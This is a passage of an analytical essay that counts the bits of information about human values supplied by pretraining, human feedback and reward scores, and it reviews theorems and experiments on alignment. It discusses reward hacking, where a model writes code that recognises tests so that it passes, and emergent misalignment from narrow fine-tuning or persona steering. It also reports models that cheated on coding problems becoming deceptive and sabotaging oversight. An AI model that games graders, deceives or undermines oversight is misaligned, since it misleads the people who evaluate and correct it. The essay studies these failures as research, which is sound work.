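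Zhu and colleagues found something similar outside mathematics. They trained one adapter with 102,400 scored attempts, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it and rounded the smaller one's numbers to five levels. The small adapter kept 84% to 97% of the first one's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, while being about 15,000 times more compressible. Their formula includes an accuracy penalty for the size of an update, which implies that the small adapter takes up several thousand bits.

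These tests measure how large a change the tasks required, not how much information the scores supplied. A small adapter would also match full fine-tuning if the scores carried a million bits and the model needed only a thousand of them. The results therefore fit the limit of 1 bit per attempt but don't prove it, whereas the calculation with A, r and G does.

### Whether a long gradient carries more than the score

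One objection to the calculation is that the model receives much more than a single number. The score is multiplied into a *gradient*, a list of changes, one for each trainable weight. The list can have billions of entries, so it may seem to contain far more than 1 bit.

Thinking Machines answers this for *policy-gradient* methods, the usual kind in language model training. The update is the product of two parts:

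update = (direction that makes this attempt more likely) × (score relative to the average)

The model's weights and its attempt determine the direction of the update, so anyone with a copy of both could calculate it without knowing anything about the grader. Only the score depends on the grader. The direction is a long list of numbers, but multiplying it by the score adds no information about the grader beyond what the score contains.

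Suppose the grader rewards either answers under 100 words or answers over 100 words, and the model writes an 80-word answer. The score shows only which of the two rules the grader follows, which is 1 bit of information, even though it determines the direction in which billions of weights move. A gradient with more entries applies that bit to more weights without adding information.

The argument depends on the attempt containing no information about the grader. That is true when a model answers a mathematics question on its own, but it can be false when an agent uses tools. If a test program prints "expected 12, got 15", the attempt includes part of the answer, and the training update can carry more information than the score alone. Thinking Machines also says the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. Other kinds of reinforcement learning train a system to predict what it will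 observe, which could give it much more information per attempt.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Rewards improve models quickly even though they supply so little information, probably because that information is all about the task. Every bit in an accurate score concerns whether a proof is correct, for example, or whether a program runs. Most of the bits in pretraining text have as little to do with such questions as they have to do with values.

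The 13-parameter experiments support this explanation. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training does worse at small sizes because it treats every token of an example as equally important, so the model has to store incidental details along with the useful method. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples new attempts, so features that affect the score accumulate while irrelevant ones cancel out.

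The model's starting point matters just as much. A pretrained model already knows algebra and has seen many worked solutions, so training may only need to make it use the right method more often. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adapters with under 0.5% of a model's parameters matched full reinforcement learning on two mathematics tests, and attributes this to reasoning patterns the base model already had. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mainly change the model's style, such as how long it reasons before answering.

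The limit still holds under this explanation. Scores can't teach a language from scratch, because a model that never passes receives no information from them. Pretraining must first get the model to pass sometimes. This is compatible with Ord's view that reinforcement learning improves depth more than breadth.

A few bits of reward information can have a large effect on behavior. The number of bits limits how many alternatives training can choose between, but not how different they are. One bit can select between a model that refuses every request and one that accepts them all, and 208 bits can select among more than 10^62 versions of a model. Small training signals can also change a model's behavior well beyond the task it was trained on.

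### How many of the bits concern values

An outcome reward carries information about human values only to the extent that the grader does, so it can't supply any that developers left out of the grader.

Many graders contain almost no information about human values, because a person who cares about others and a person who wants to defraud them would give the same arithmetic the same score. Zhu and colleagues, for example, passed a general-knowledge answer only if it matched the reference answer exactly and appeared inside a specified marker. Such scores reflect the reference answers and the format. They also show that somebody wanted correct answers, but the pretrained model could have predicted that.

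By Thinking Machines' count, DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model on 5.3 million attempts, so the scores carried at most 5.3 million bits. Even if every bit had concerned values, the total would have been about 5% of the lowest estimate of N, 10^8 bits, and 0.03% of the 20 billion bits for a machine that knows nothing about people. The scores probably carried only a tiny fraction of that much information about values.

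Counting the information developers put into their graders gives a better estimate. Suppose a developer has graders for 1,000 kinds of task, and each reflects ten yes-or-no decisions about acceptable conduct, such as failing a program that passes its tests but deletes the user's files. The graders then contain 10,000 bits about values, and the rewards can't supply more than that, however many attempts the model makes. If the grader is an AI model that judges conduct, its knowledge of values comes from its own training and instructions, which the counts for pretraining and human feedback already include. A reasonable range for outcome rewards is therefore 0 to 10^4 bits about values.

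A flawed grader also supplies bits, but they are about the grader rather than human values. Suppose a model can either repair a program properly, which passes the tests 60% of the time, or write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected outputs, which passes 95% of the time. After a few dozen attempts of each kind, there is little doubt that the second method earns more. Since that is true of this grader, collecting more scores only reinforces the cheating. Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical grid agent, which edits its own simulator, goes wrong in the same way.

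Mutual information doesn't reveal this problem, because it measures how closely two things are related, not whether they agree. A grader that passed only the answers people would reject would carry as much information about their values as a perfect one. Someone who knew the grader was reversed could learn what people want from its scores, but a training algorithm without that knowledge would make the answers people reject more common.

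Flawed rewards can therefore increase the number of bits that other training must supply. If a pretrained model chooses the proper repair half the time, selecting that repair takes 1 bit. If flawed rewards reduce the probability to one in 1,000, it takes about 10 bits.

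## Checking the proofs that feedback is too narrow

By the estimates so far, human feedback supplies at most about a million bits about values, and outcome rewards at most about ten thousand. Several recent papers try to prove that feedback is too narrow without first estimating how many bits it takes to specify human values. Their mathematics is mostly standard, but their conclusions about real training depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

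### Fano's inequality

Suppose one of M equally likely candidates is correct, and a learner has to name it after receiving some information. *Fano's inequality* sets a minimum on how often the learner will be wrong.

With 2^20 candidates, or about a million, the learner starts with 20 bits of uncertainty. If it receives 1 bit of information, 19 bits remain. Those 19 bits cover two unknowns. One is whether the learner's best guess is right, which is worth at most 1 bit. The other is which candidate is right if the guess is wrong, which is worth at most 20 bits but arises only as often as the guess is wrong. So 19 ≤ 1 + 20 × P, where P is the probability of a wrong guess, and P must be at least 0.9. In general, a learner with I bits of information has

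P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

The true error rate is often much higher than the lower bound from Fano's inequality. After a single yes-or-no answer, half a million candidates remain, so the learner will almost certainly guess wrong. The inequality is useful because it holds for any learning method and any kind of information, even if noisy.

### An error floor for feedback

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, the independent researcher Wenjun Cao applies the inequality to human feedback. What a person wants, U, becomes an internal judgment, H, which the person expresses as a signal, Y, such as a rating. The learner sees Y and some public context, S, such as the user's prompt, and then chooses an action. Each action has a loss between 0 and 1, depending on how badly it serves U. Cao proves that the average loss is at least

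(ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

where

- M is the number of value profiles that the learner has to tell apart. Each profile comes with one action that suits it.
- ε is the largest loss a profile suffers from its own action.
- Δ is the extra loss from a mix-up, so an action that suits a different profile has a loss of at least ε + Δ.
- C is a limit on how much information one signal carries about U. In each context it is the smaller of two capacities, that of the judgment and that of its expression, and C is the average over contexts.
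- log 2 equals 1 when all the quantities are in bits.

If the second factor is negative, the floor is zero. The proof assumes that any action suits at most one profile. The average loss is then at least (ε + Δ) times the probability of choosing an action for the wrong profile, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on that probability.

With about a million profiles (M = 2^20) and 1 bit of feedback, the second factor is 0.9. If every mix-up is a complete disaster (ε + Δ = 1), the average loss is at least 0.9. If ε + Δ is only 0.01, the average loss is at least 0.009. The formula therefore depends separately on how complex values are, measured by log M, and how fragile they are, measured by the harm a mistake does, ε + Δ. Cao's theorem doesn't show that either number is large for human values.

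When M is large, Δ is often small. In one of Cao's examples, the learner ranks items, and the loss is the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. Nine items have 362,880 possible orders, or 18.5 bits, but some orders differ in only one of the 36 pairs. Δ is therefore 1/36, and the floor after 1 bit of feedback is only about 0.025.

The assumption that an action suits at most one profile is also strong. People with very different values would all approve of an AI that refused to help poison a neighbor. If the million profiles fall into 1,024 groups, and everyone in a group would accept the same action, the learner only needs to identify the group. Then log₂ M is 10 instead of 20, and the factor after 1 bit is 0.8. Cao acknowledges that researchers would have to check this assumption for each task.

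### Whether more labels help

The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula. Cao concludes that, for a fixed M and C, "more samples alone cannot lower the risk", and suggests that this may help explain why problems such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, remain after feedback training. The conclusion is correct in Cao's setting, but most people who talk about aligning an AI with human values have a different setting in mind.

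In the theorem, the learner acts on one signal about one target. Earlier labels could teach it to interpret signals better, but the floor already applies to the best possible interpreter. Cao's calculation for a whole dataset draws each example's target independently. A million one-bit labels can then carry up to a million bits in total, but at most one bit about any particular target. Similarly, if a million hotel guests with unrelated tastes each answered one yes-or-no question, the hotel would learn at most one bit about each guest.

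Labels about the values most people share all concern one fixed set of values, so n independent labels that each carry C bits about it together carry up to nC bits. For M = 2^20, the second factor becomes 1 − (nC + 1)/20. The table uses one-bit labels and compares this factor with the actual chance of choosing the wrong profile when every answer is accurate and halves the remaining candidates.

| Labels | Factor in the floor | Actual chance of a wrong choice |
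|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 0.20 | 97% |
| 19 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% |

The floor reaches zero after 19 labels, although two candidates still fit all the answers and the learner still needs one more label to choose between them. At 0.36 bits per label, the earlier estimate for a typical human comparison, the floor reaches zero after 53 labels.

A weaker version of Cao's claim holds, because even independent labels can't supply information that people's judgments never reveal. Suppose the 20 bits describe 20 features of people's values, and ratings depend on only 12 of them. No number of ratings can then supply more than 12 bits, and the factor never falls below 1 − 13/20, or 0.35. A bias that all raters share can have a similar effect. A wider channel of the same kind wouldn't lower such a floor, because the floor results from what the ratings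 leave out.

Cao's original setting does fit some real problems, such as serving individual users whose wishes differ. If there are 2^20 kinds of user and mistaking one kind for another gives a loss of 1, keeping the average loss to 0.05 or less requires at least 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18 bits about each user. A thumbs-up can't carry that much, though a sentence or two might. With 2^40 kinds of user, the minimum is 37 bits, which supports Cao's point that serving people with more varied values takes richer feedback.

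Even here, the theorem assumes that all M profiles are equally likely and that the context contains no information about which one is right. A pretrained model starts with more knowledge than that. If its training text has already narrowed a million profiles to 16 plausible ones, 4 bits remain to be learned. One perfect label then gives a factor of 0.5, and three give a factor of zero.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

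*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) instead counts the bits that people and AI systems must exchange before they agree. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, describes N agents and M objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. The agents have different information about which state is the real one. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

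Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of communication needs at least M × N² × log(1/ε) bits to achieve this, up to a constant factor. The N² appears because every pair of agents has to agree. The agents in the proof are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so the limit doesn't come from human error or weak algorithms.

According to the first version of the paper, each pair needs log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits per objective, or about 5.6 bits for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. One person and one AI system would therefore need about 5,600 bits to agree on 1,000 objectives. The highest estimate for human feedback, 920,000 bits, would be enough for about 165,000 objectives.

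Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on M, and the proof doesn't estimate M for human values. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and points out that M could be as large as the number of states of the world. Fifty yes-or-no features distinguish about 10^15 states, and a separate objective for each state would take about 6 × 10^15 bits, or 60 times the information in the pretraining text of a large model. But people's values don't seem to be a separate objective for each state. Someone who objects to theft in a shop also objects to it in a garden. The number of bits needed grows in proportion to M only if agreement on one objective doesn't help with the others. Marklund and colleagues' basic theorem makes a similar assumption, that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the rest.

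### What the agents already agree on

Nayebi's framework is more general than most earlier work on agreement because it lets agents start with different priors. But in the worst case that Nayebi uses to prove the lower bound, the agents share a prior and know the objective, which is to add up numbers that each agent holds privately. Suppose Alice's number is 0.37, Bob's is 0.82, and the score is their average. Both know how to calculate the score, but neither can estimate it well until they have exchanged enough digits.

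The bits in this example convey private facts, and the agents don't disagree about values. The proof applies to alignment to the extent that a person's values resemble Alice's number, which is random, so Bob can't guess it from anything he has already learned. A model trained on human writing can guess a great deal about the moral judgments that most people share, but one person's unusual preferences are more like Alice's number.

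Differences in prior beliefs do affect the other bounds in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. Nayebi measures these differences by ν, which is zero when the agents share a prior. The bound for methods that don't leave the agents' beliefs further apart than they began has ν + log(1/ε) in place of log(1/ε). Here ν is at most 1, so at ε = 0.01, where log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6, even very different priors raise the bound by no more than about 15%.

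The other bound is much larger. It applies to agents who first construct a common prior by a particular procedure, using messages that can shift the relative likelihood of two states only by a limited factor per bit. The number of bits required for each pair and objective then includes a term D × ν, where D is the number of states. With a million states, this term is 100,000 bits at ν = 0.1, 1,000 bits at ν = 0.001, and zero at ν = 0. It therefore depends heavily on how closely a model's beliefs match people's before the exchange starts, and pretraining on human text plausibly brings them closer.

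Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible, and gives an upper limit on the number of messages needed. For the example with 1,000 objectives, one person and one AI system, the formula gives about 5 × 10^17 messages, compared with a lower bound of about 5,600 bits. Both figures ignore constant factors. The amount of communication actually needed for any particular set of values could be almost anywhere between them, so the formulas can't replace an estimate of how many bits human values take.

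Another of Nayebi's results doesn't depend on how many bits an exchange carries. If dangerous situations are rare, developers who check only a limited sample will miss some of them. A random sample of 100,000 cases, for example, has about a 90% chance of missing a situation that comes up once in a million. Nayebi recommends concentrating human oversight on safety-critical situations instead of covering everything evenly, which makes sense however complex human values are.

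### Agents that notice different things

Nixon derives a minimum rate of communication between agents with different amounts of memory. Agents with more memory can distinguish more situations. In one example, an agent with 16 units of memory distinguishes 781 kinds of history, while an agent with one unit distinguishes 289. If the first agent's intentions depend on differences that the second can't see, it has to send at least log₂ 781 − log₂ 289, or about 1.4, extra bits per step. Below that rate, the second agent sometimes can't carry out what the first one intends. This formula assumes that all the kinds of history are about equally common. In one test with more structured behavior, the required rate was up to 19 times lower than the rate calculated from such counts.

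Nixon applies this to human feedback by treating the AI as the sender, with more memory, and the human as the receiver, with less. But in feedback about values, the human is the sender. When a person with a coarser view of the situation sends information to an AI with a finer one, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. The theorem is more relevant to whether a powerful AI can explain its intentions to the people checking its work. Its bound is also a rate per step, so a longer explanation can carry more information.

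### Whether pretraining avoids the limit

In an online discussion with Nayebi, Dearnaley suggested that needing a lot of bits is less of a problem if most of the alignment process happens during pretraining. Even if human values are large, complex and fragile, a model might work out almost all of them from its training text once it has the right pointer.

Nayebi replied that using a pointer doesn't avoid the lower bound. A pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, and to build that index the model must resolve the same ambiguity during pretraining. The bound applies at whatever stage developers supply the bits. Dearnaley called this obvious, but argued that some bits are much easier to supply than others, since pretraining provides more information than a network can store.

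They agree about the total, and Dearnaley's point about cost seems right. The 10^14 bits in pretraining text are about 100 million times the highest estimate for human feedback. People wrote most of this text for other reasons, so developers don't have to pay anyone to produce it, whereas they pay raters for every comparison.

A pointer selects something the model already represents, so it can be much shorter than a full description. Suppose a model has learned to represent 2^20 different value systems during pretraining, each of which would take 10^8 bits to write out. Developers then need to supply only 20 bits to select one, which is about 56 typical comparisons if none of them repeat information. Nayebi is right that the full descriptions have to come from somewhere. But pretraining need not determine which value system the model will pursue, so developers still have to supply those 20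 bits. The example also assumes that one of the learned value systems is acceptable and that the comparisons select it. The proofs establish neither.

### What the proofs require of real training

Cao's theorem becomes much more useful if Y stands for everything the system has learned about human values, from text as well as from people. C is then the total information supplied, which grows as developers add data. The floor is negligible only if C is close to log₂ M bits or more. If log₂ M is 10^8, human feedback supplies 920,000 bits and pretraining supplies none, the second factor is 0.99. If pretraining supplies 10^8 relevant bits, the factor is zero. Read this way, the theorem shows that no learning algorithm can make up for a shortage of information, but it doesn't show that there is a shortage. The proofs therefore add no separate minimum to the comparison.

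The decisive measurement is how much uncertainty about people's judgments remains after pretraining, and how fast it falls as developers add feedback. Cao lists measuring the capacity of feedback as a priority for future work. Researchers could ask a pretrained model to predict people's judgments about new situations, record its average surprise in bits, and subtract the part that comes from people answering inconsistently. They could then repeat the test after training on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels. If the remaining surprise kept falling toward zero, additional labels would still be supplying information about people's judgments. If it leveled off well above zero, the feedback would be leaving something out, and the permanent kind of floor would apply.

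The test should give extra weight to situations where a mistake would be catastrophic, because the floor also depends on ε + Δ.

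## Estimating what is still needed after pretraining

The estimates from books, childhoods and the genome put N between 10^8 and about 2 × 10^10 bits, while a generous count of human feedback comes to less than a million bits. But developers who collect human feedback already have a pretrained model, so the feedback should be compared with the conditional figure, the number of bits needed to select acceptable values for a system that already represents them.

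Suppose a pretrained model can portray 1,000 characters, all equally likely, and one of them has acceptable values. Picking that character takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If 100 of the characters are acceptable, picking any one of them takes about 3.3 bits.

The conditional figure is this small only if the model represents acceptable values in a form that training can select. Developers also need a signal that is about those values and not something similar.

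### Natural abstractions

Wentworth argued in the 2020 online essay *Alignment By Default* that prediction alone may give a model a usable representation of human values. He first considers a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation predicts everything these people do, so it must contain their values somewhere. But an AI could pursue those values only if someone specified how to find them among the molecules, and that specification might be very long.

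Neural networks trained for prediction are often much more convenient than the simulation, because many have a single neuron, or a single direction in their internal activity, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and discards the rest. The exact position of a molecule in a leaf makes no detectable difference to an observer across a field, so a system with limited capacity predicts better if it represents the tree and ignores the molecules.

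Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural abstraction even though evolution assembled them from whatever helped people reproduce. Trees are also a product of evolutionary accidents, he says, and people probably have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later said this figure was for the things people care about, such as trees and other people, and raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

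### Bits about the wrong thing

Wentworth was much more pessimistic about selecting the right representation. Any data on what people want is only a proxy for what they want, and a capable learner may model the proxy instead. He hoped noisy data might prevent this. The learner might use its concept of human values if the data were good enough to favor that concept but too poor to reveal how people had produced them. He warned that there may be no such level of quality.

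Given a simple representation, he put the chance of success by this route at 10% to 20%. Multiplying that by the 70% chance of such a representation gives 7% to 14%, and his overall estimate was about 10%. He thought the most likely failure was a system optimized to look as though it did what people wanted.

A commenter added that a model trained on text will also represent what various groups of people say about values. Human feedback records what people say, so one of these concepts will probably fit the feedback better than the values themselves. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the approach to fail even if natural abstractions exist.

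Suppose a model represents both "good for people" and "what raters approve of", and starts out 1,000 times as likely to adopt the first, a head start of 10 bits. Raters report their approval incorrectly 16.4% of the time, and the two concepts give different answers to 2% of the questions. A label on one of those questions provides about 1.6 bits of evidence for rater approval on average, which works out to 0.03 bits per label over all questions. An ideal learner would lose the head start after about 320 labels. If the concepts differed on only one question in 10,000, the head start would last for about 63,000 labels.

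This is a concrete version of Wentworth's caution that the hard part is getting bits that are about human values. He sees this as the same difficulty as getting any mathematical function to refer reliably to a particular thing in the world. He also agreed that developers could avoid part of this difficulty by sticking to limited tasks. If they can describe the effect they want in terms of natural abstractions, the description needn't be about human values.

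### How few bits it takes to adapt a model

Early evidence that a pretrained model needs little further information came from attempts to make one behave like an assistant. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model called LIMA on 1,000 examples, and it followed instructions well. Lin and colleagues' URIAL method (2024) left the weights unchanged and used a prompt with a few example answers. If the answers averaged 200 tokens, LIMA's examples contained roughly 600,000 bits, most of them about wording, while three examples in a prompt contained about 1,800. Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people.

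Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made this hypothesis measurable by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. They found upper limits on this length for programs that could use a pretrained model by building many such programs and taking the shortest that reached each score. The programs contained compressed prompts, compressed training examples or the weights of small adapters.

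The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, a little over half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Without pretraining, none of the programs tested got a smaller model above 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

Following instructions took much more information. The models reached their best scores only with programs slightly longer than 10^7 bits, ten times the highest estimate for human feedback. This is an upper limit, because shorter programs may exist. But instruction following is closer than arithmetic to what human feedback teaches, so this is a reason not to assume that every useful pointer is tiny.

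### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Researchers have since found that a small signal can also select the wrong behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

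In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A single score supplies little information, so they inferred that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the retrained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

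The change to the model can be very small. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, that adapter would have 10,000 numbers, or 160,000 bits at 16 bits each.

Researchers can describe an even smaller change with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each with its own direction. Adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activity, called steering, strengthens that feature. Wang and colleagues found that one feature out of 2.1 million, which they named "toxic persona", was especially effective at making GPT-4o misaligned or restoring its normal behavior. Identifying one of 2.1 million features takes 21 bits.

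In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four openly available models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice or, for comparison, good advice. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each. After harmful training, between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after good training. Steering a single feature in one model raised the rate to 62%. Steering randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so steering doesn't simply break the model.

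That model's sparse autoencoder had about 262,000 features. Naming one takes 18 bits, and choosing among 16 strengths takes 4 more, for a total of 22. Without the autoencoder, specifying the same intervention means writing out a direction of about 5,400 numbers, which takes about 86,000 bits at 16 bits each. The claim that "22 bits make a model evil" therefore holds only if the autoencoder is already available.

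### Training as the choice of a character

A common explanation for these results is that training selects among characters the model can already portray. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to Anthropic's shorter account, *persona selection model*, a model can already play an assistant after pretraining alone, and later training adjusts how that character responds.

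On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a careless character gives bad advice half the time and a conscientious one gives it 1% of the time. Each piece of bad advice is then log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.6 bits, of evidence for the careless character. Ten such examples provide 56 bits, enough to outweigh almost any plausible prior in favor of the conscientious one. Since a character who is careless about car brakes is usually careless about medicine too, the model's behavior changes in both areas.

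The same calculation explains why educational insecure code was harmless. A conscientious teacher would also write it on request, so it supplies almost no evidence about character. Good advice is weaker evidence than bad advice because the careless character often gives good advice too. Each good answer supplies about 1 bit in favor of the conscientious character, and in this example the evidence favors the careless one if more than about 15% of the advice is bad. In the mixtures Wang and colleagues tested, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Real models therefore don't follow the simple calculation exactly, and a mixed character, such as a decent person who writes bad code, may sometimes fit the data better.

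Vetter and colleagues' results also suggest that the evidence has to be about the right character. They searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model generated from the same content did. One explanation is that a villainous answer to a user's question is much stronger evidence of how the Assistant behaves than a story about a villain. Vetter and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the response format or the model-generated phrasing plays an important role.

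### Few bits in either direction

If a few bits are enough to select a good character, a similarly small error could select a bad one. In one result from Vetter and colleagues, training on harmful medical data made misaligned answers 55 times as common. By Pass's measure, that is an increase of about 6 bits, less than the information in 20 typical comparisons. Developers who rely on a short pointer therefore have to guard against errors of about that size, such as a flawed grader or a batch of bad examples. Wang and colleagues recommend checking data most carefully near the end of training.

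Ordinary training errors seem to do less harm than training on deliberately bad advice. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding problems, the models became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, but they didn't become broadly malicious.

A small amount of data can also correct the damage. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of training on insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that misaligned models had also lost activity in some other features, and that restoring it could make them behave normally again.

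It is uncertain how easily the damage can be reversed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model, and further harmful training had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful training could misalign the restored model again. Some of what the model seemed to learn about good conduct may therefore have been about answer length.

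### Low-dimensional values

The online post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, which credits evolution with squeezing human motivation through narrow channels, makes the success of short signals depend on how many independent quantities values involve. It relies on a result by Abbeel and Ng about learning from demonstrations. If a person's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, a learner needs no more than about

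m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations to perform nearly as well as the person. Here ε is the tolerated loss, δ is the chance of failure, and γ determines how far ahead the person plans. With a loss of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives:

| Planning horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

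The post treats 20 billion demonstrations as the minimum for complex values and concludes that learning such values would be hopeless. Abbeel and Ng prove that this many demonstrations are enough, but this doesn't show that fewer would fail. The planning horizon also changes the result by a factor of 100, about as much as the number of features does.

The argument looks weaker still when the information is counted in bits. Specifying each weight to one part in ten takes 3.3 bits, so 10 features need 33 bits and 1,000 need 3,300. Human feedback could plausibly supply either amount, at least if its questions cover all the features. Values with fewer dimensions take less feedback to learn, but a model that already represents the features may be able to learn the weights even when there are many dimensions.

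There is some evidence that the number is low. The post cites a study in which four components that accounted for about 15% of the variance reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training. It also proposes a test. If values have about 10 dimensions, predictions about people's choices should improve more slowly after about 150 comparisons.

These results wouldn't show that values are simple, just as a single direction for "elephant" doesn't show that elephants are simple. Another participant doubted that evolution's bottleneck explains anything, because any effective learner already needs a strong preference for simplicity. The post's author also conceded that AI systems may have no such bottleneck, and that this could make their values harder to infer and stabilize.

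### What a change in behavior leaves unspecified

A broad change in behavior does not prove that training has specified a complete set of values. One bit can choose between two encyclopedias without containing the text of either, and checking a few pages of the chosen one won't reveal errors in the rest.

The misaligned models didn't all acquire the same bad values. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the "toxic persona" feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to harm the user. Rao and colleagues found that a standard test using harmful requests detected little of the misalignment, although the same models gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

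Good behavior is equally incomplete evidence. A model that gave no misaligned answers among Vetter and colleagues' 240 could still give one about 1.2% of the time on the same eight questions. If 100 of 1,000 characters behave well in conversation but only one of them would also behave well with great power, conversations can supply at most 3.3 of the about 10 bits needed to identify that one. The remaining 6.6 have to come from situations in which those 100 characters would act differently from one another.

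The online post *are we aligning the model or just its mask* says that the persona selection model leaves open how much of a model's behavior its persona explains. If other parts of the model influence its actions, the bits that select a persona don't determine what those parts do.

### The length of the pointer

A reasonable range for the pointer is 10 to 10^4 bits. The low end is enough to choose one of about a thousand characters. The high end is enough to set 1,000 weights, or to specify a program like those that adapted models to school mathematics. Human feedback supplies 10^3 to 10^6 bits, so it could provide that much. The range assumes that the pretrained model already portrays a character with acceptable values. If training also has to refine that character substantially, the figure could be closer to the 10^7 bits that instruction following took, which is more than human feedback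 supplies.

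## Identifying value information that no human data contains

A pointer can select only what a model already represents, so it can't supply information that was never in the training data. Such information comes in four kinds, which need different remedies.

| Missing information | Example | Test | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded facts about living people | Whether a particular farmer would want her doctor to tell her or her family first that she is dying | She could answer today if someone asked | More data |
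| Verdicts on cases without precedent | Whether a company may make toys partly from human brain tissue | Informed people say they need to think, or their answers change with the wording | Reasoning from existing values, and sometimes a decision |
| Conclusions people would reach after long reflection | Whether it is wrong to keep chimpanzees in cages | Answers move in the same direction as people learn more | Reasoning, if it leads people to the same place |
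| Preferences that don't exist yet | What a man will want for a child he hasn't decided to have | The answer depends on a choice nobody has made | Nothing until he chooses |

Developers who confuse these kinds waste effort or mislead themselves. For example, if they survey people about a question nobody has considered, they may collect opinions that respondents invented on the spot.

### What surveys and preference data add

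The most recent wave of the World Values Survey questioned 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). That is about 1,460 people per country, enough to estimate the share who hold an opinion to within about 3 percentage points. The survey reached only one person in 85,000 worldwide, so it provides averages and little information about individuals.

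Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four models' answers with responses to this survey on 101 questions, using 13 combinations of language and country. They measured the distance between a model's answer and the spread of human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37 when the prompt was in English and named no country. It fell to between 0.27 and 0.29 when they asked the models to predict how a person from the country would answer. The improvement was largest on topics such as religion and gender roles, but questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained hard for the models.

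These distances combine the models' errors with disagreement among people, so they don't give the share of information that the models lack. Each model answer is a single option, so if 62% of people say yes and 38% say no, even the best answer is 0.38 away.

Preference data, in which people choose between a model's responses, has narrower coverage. The well-known PRISM dataset includes people from 75 countries, but over 40% of them are from the United States or the United Kingdom. How developers collect the data also limits what they learn. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes projects that give raters detailed definitions from those that let raters interpret a word like "helpful" themselves. The first approach records one view and treats disagreement as noise. The earlier estimate of 0.36 bits per comparison also treats disagreement as noise, because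 it assumes that both labelers are trying to report the same truth. But if two people want different things, their disagreement is information about each of them.

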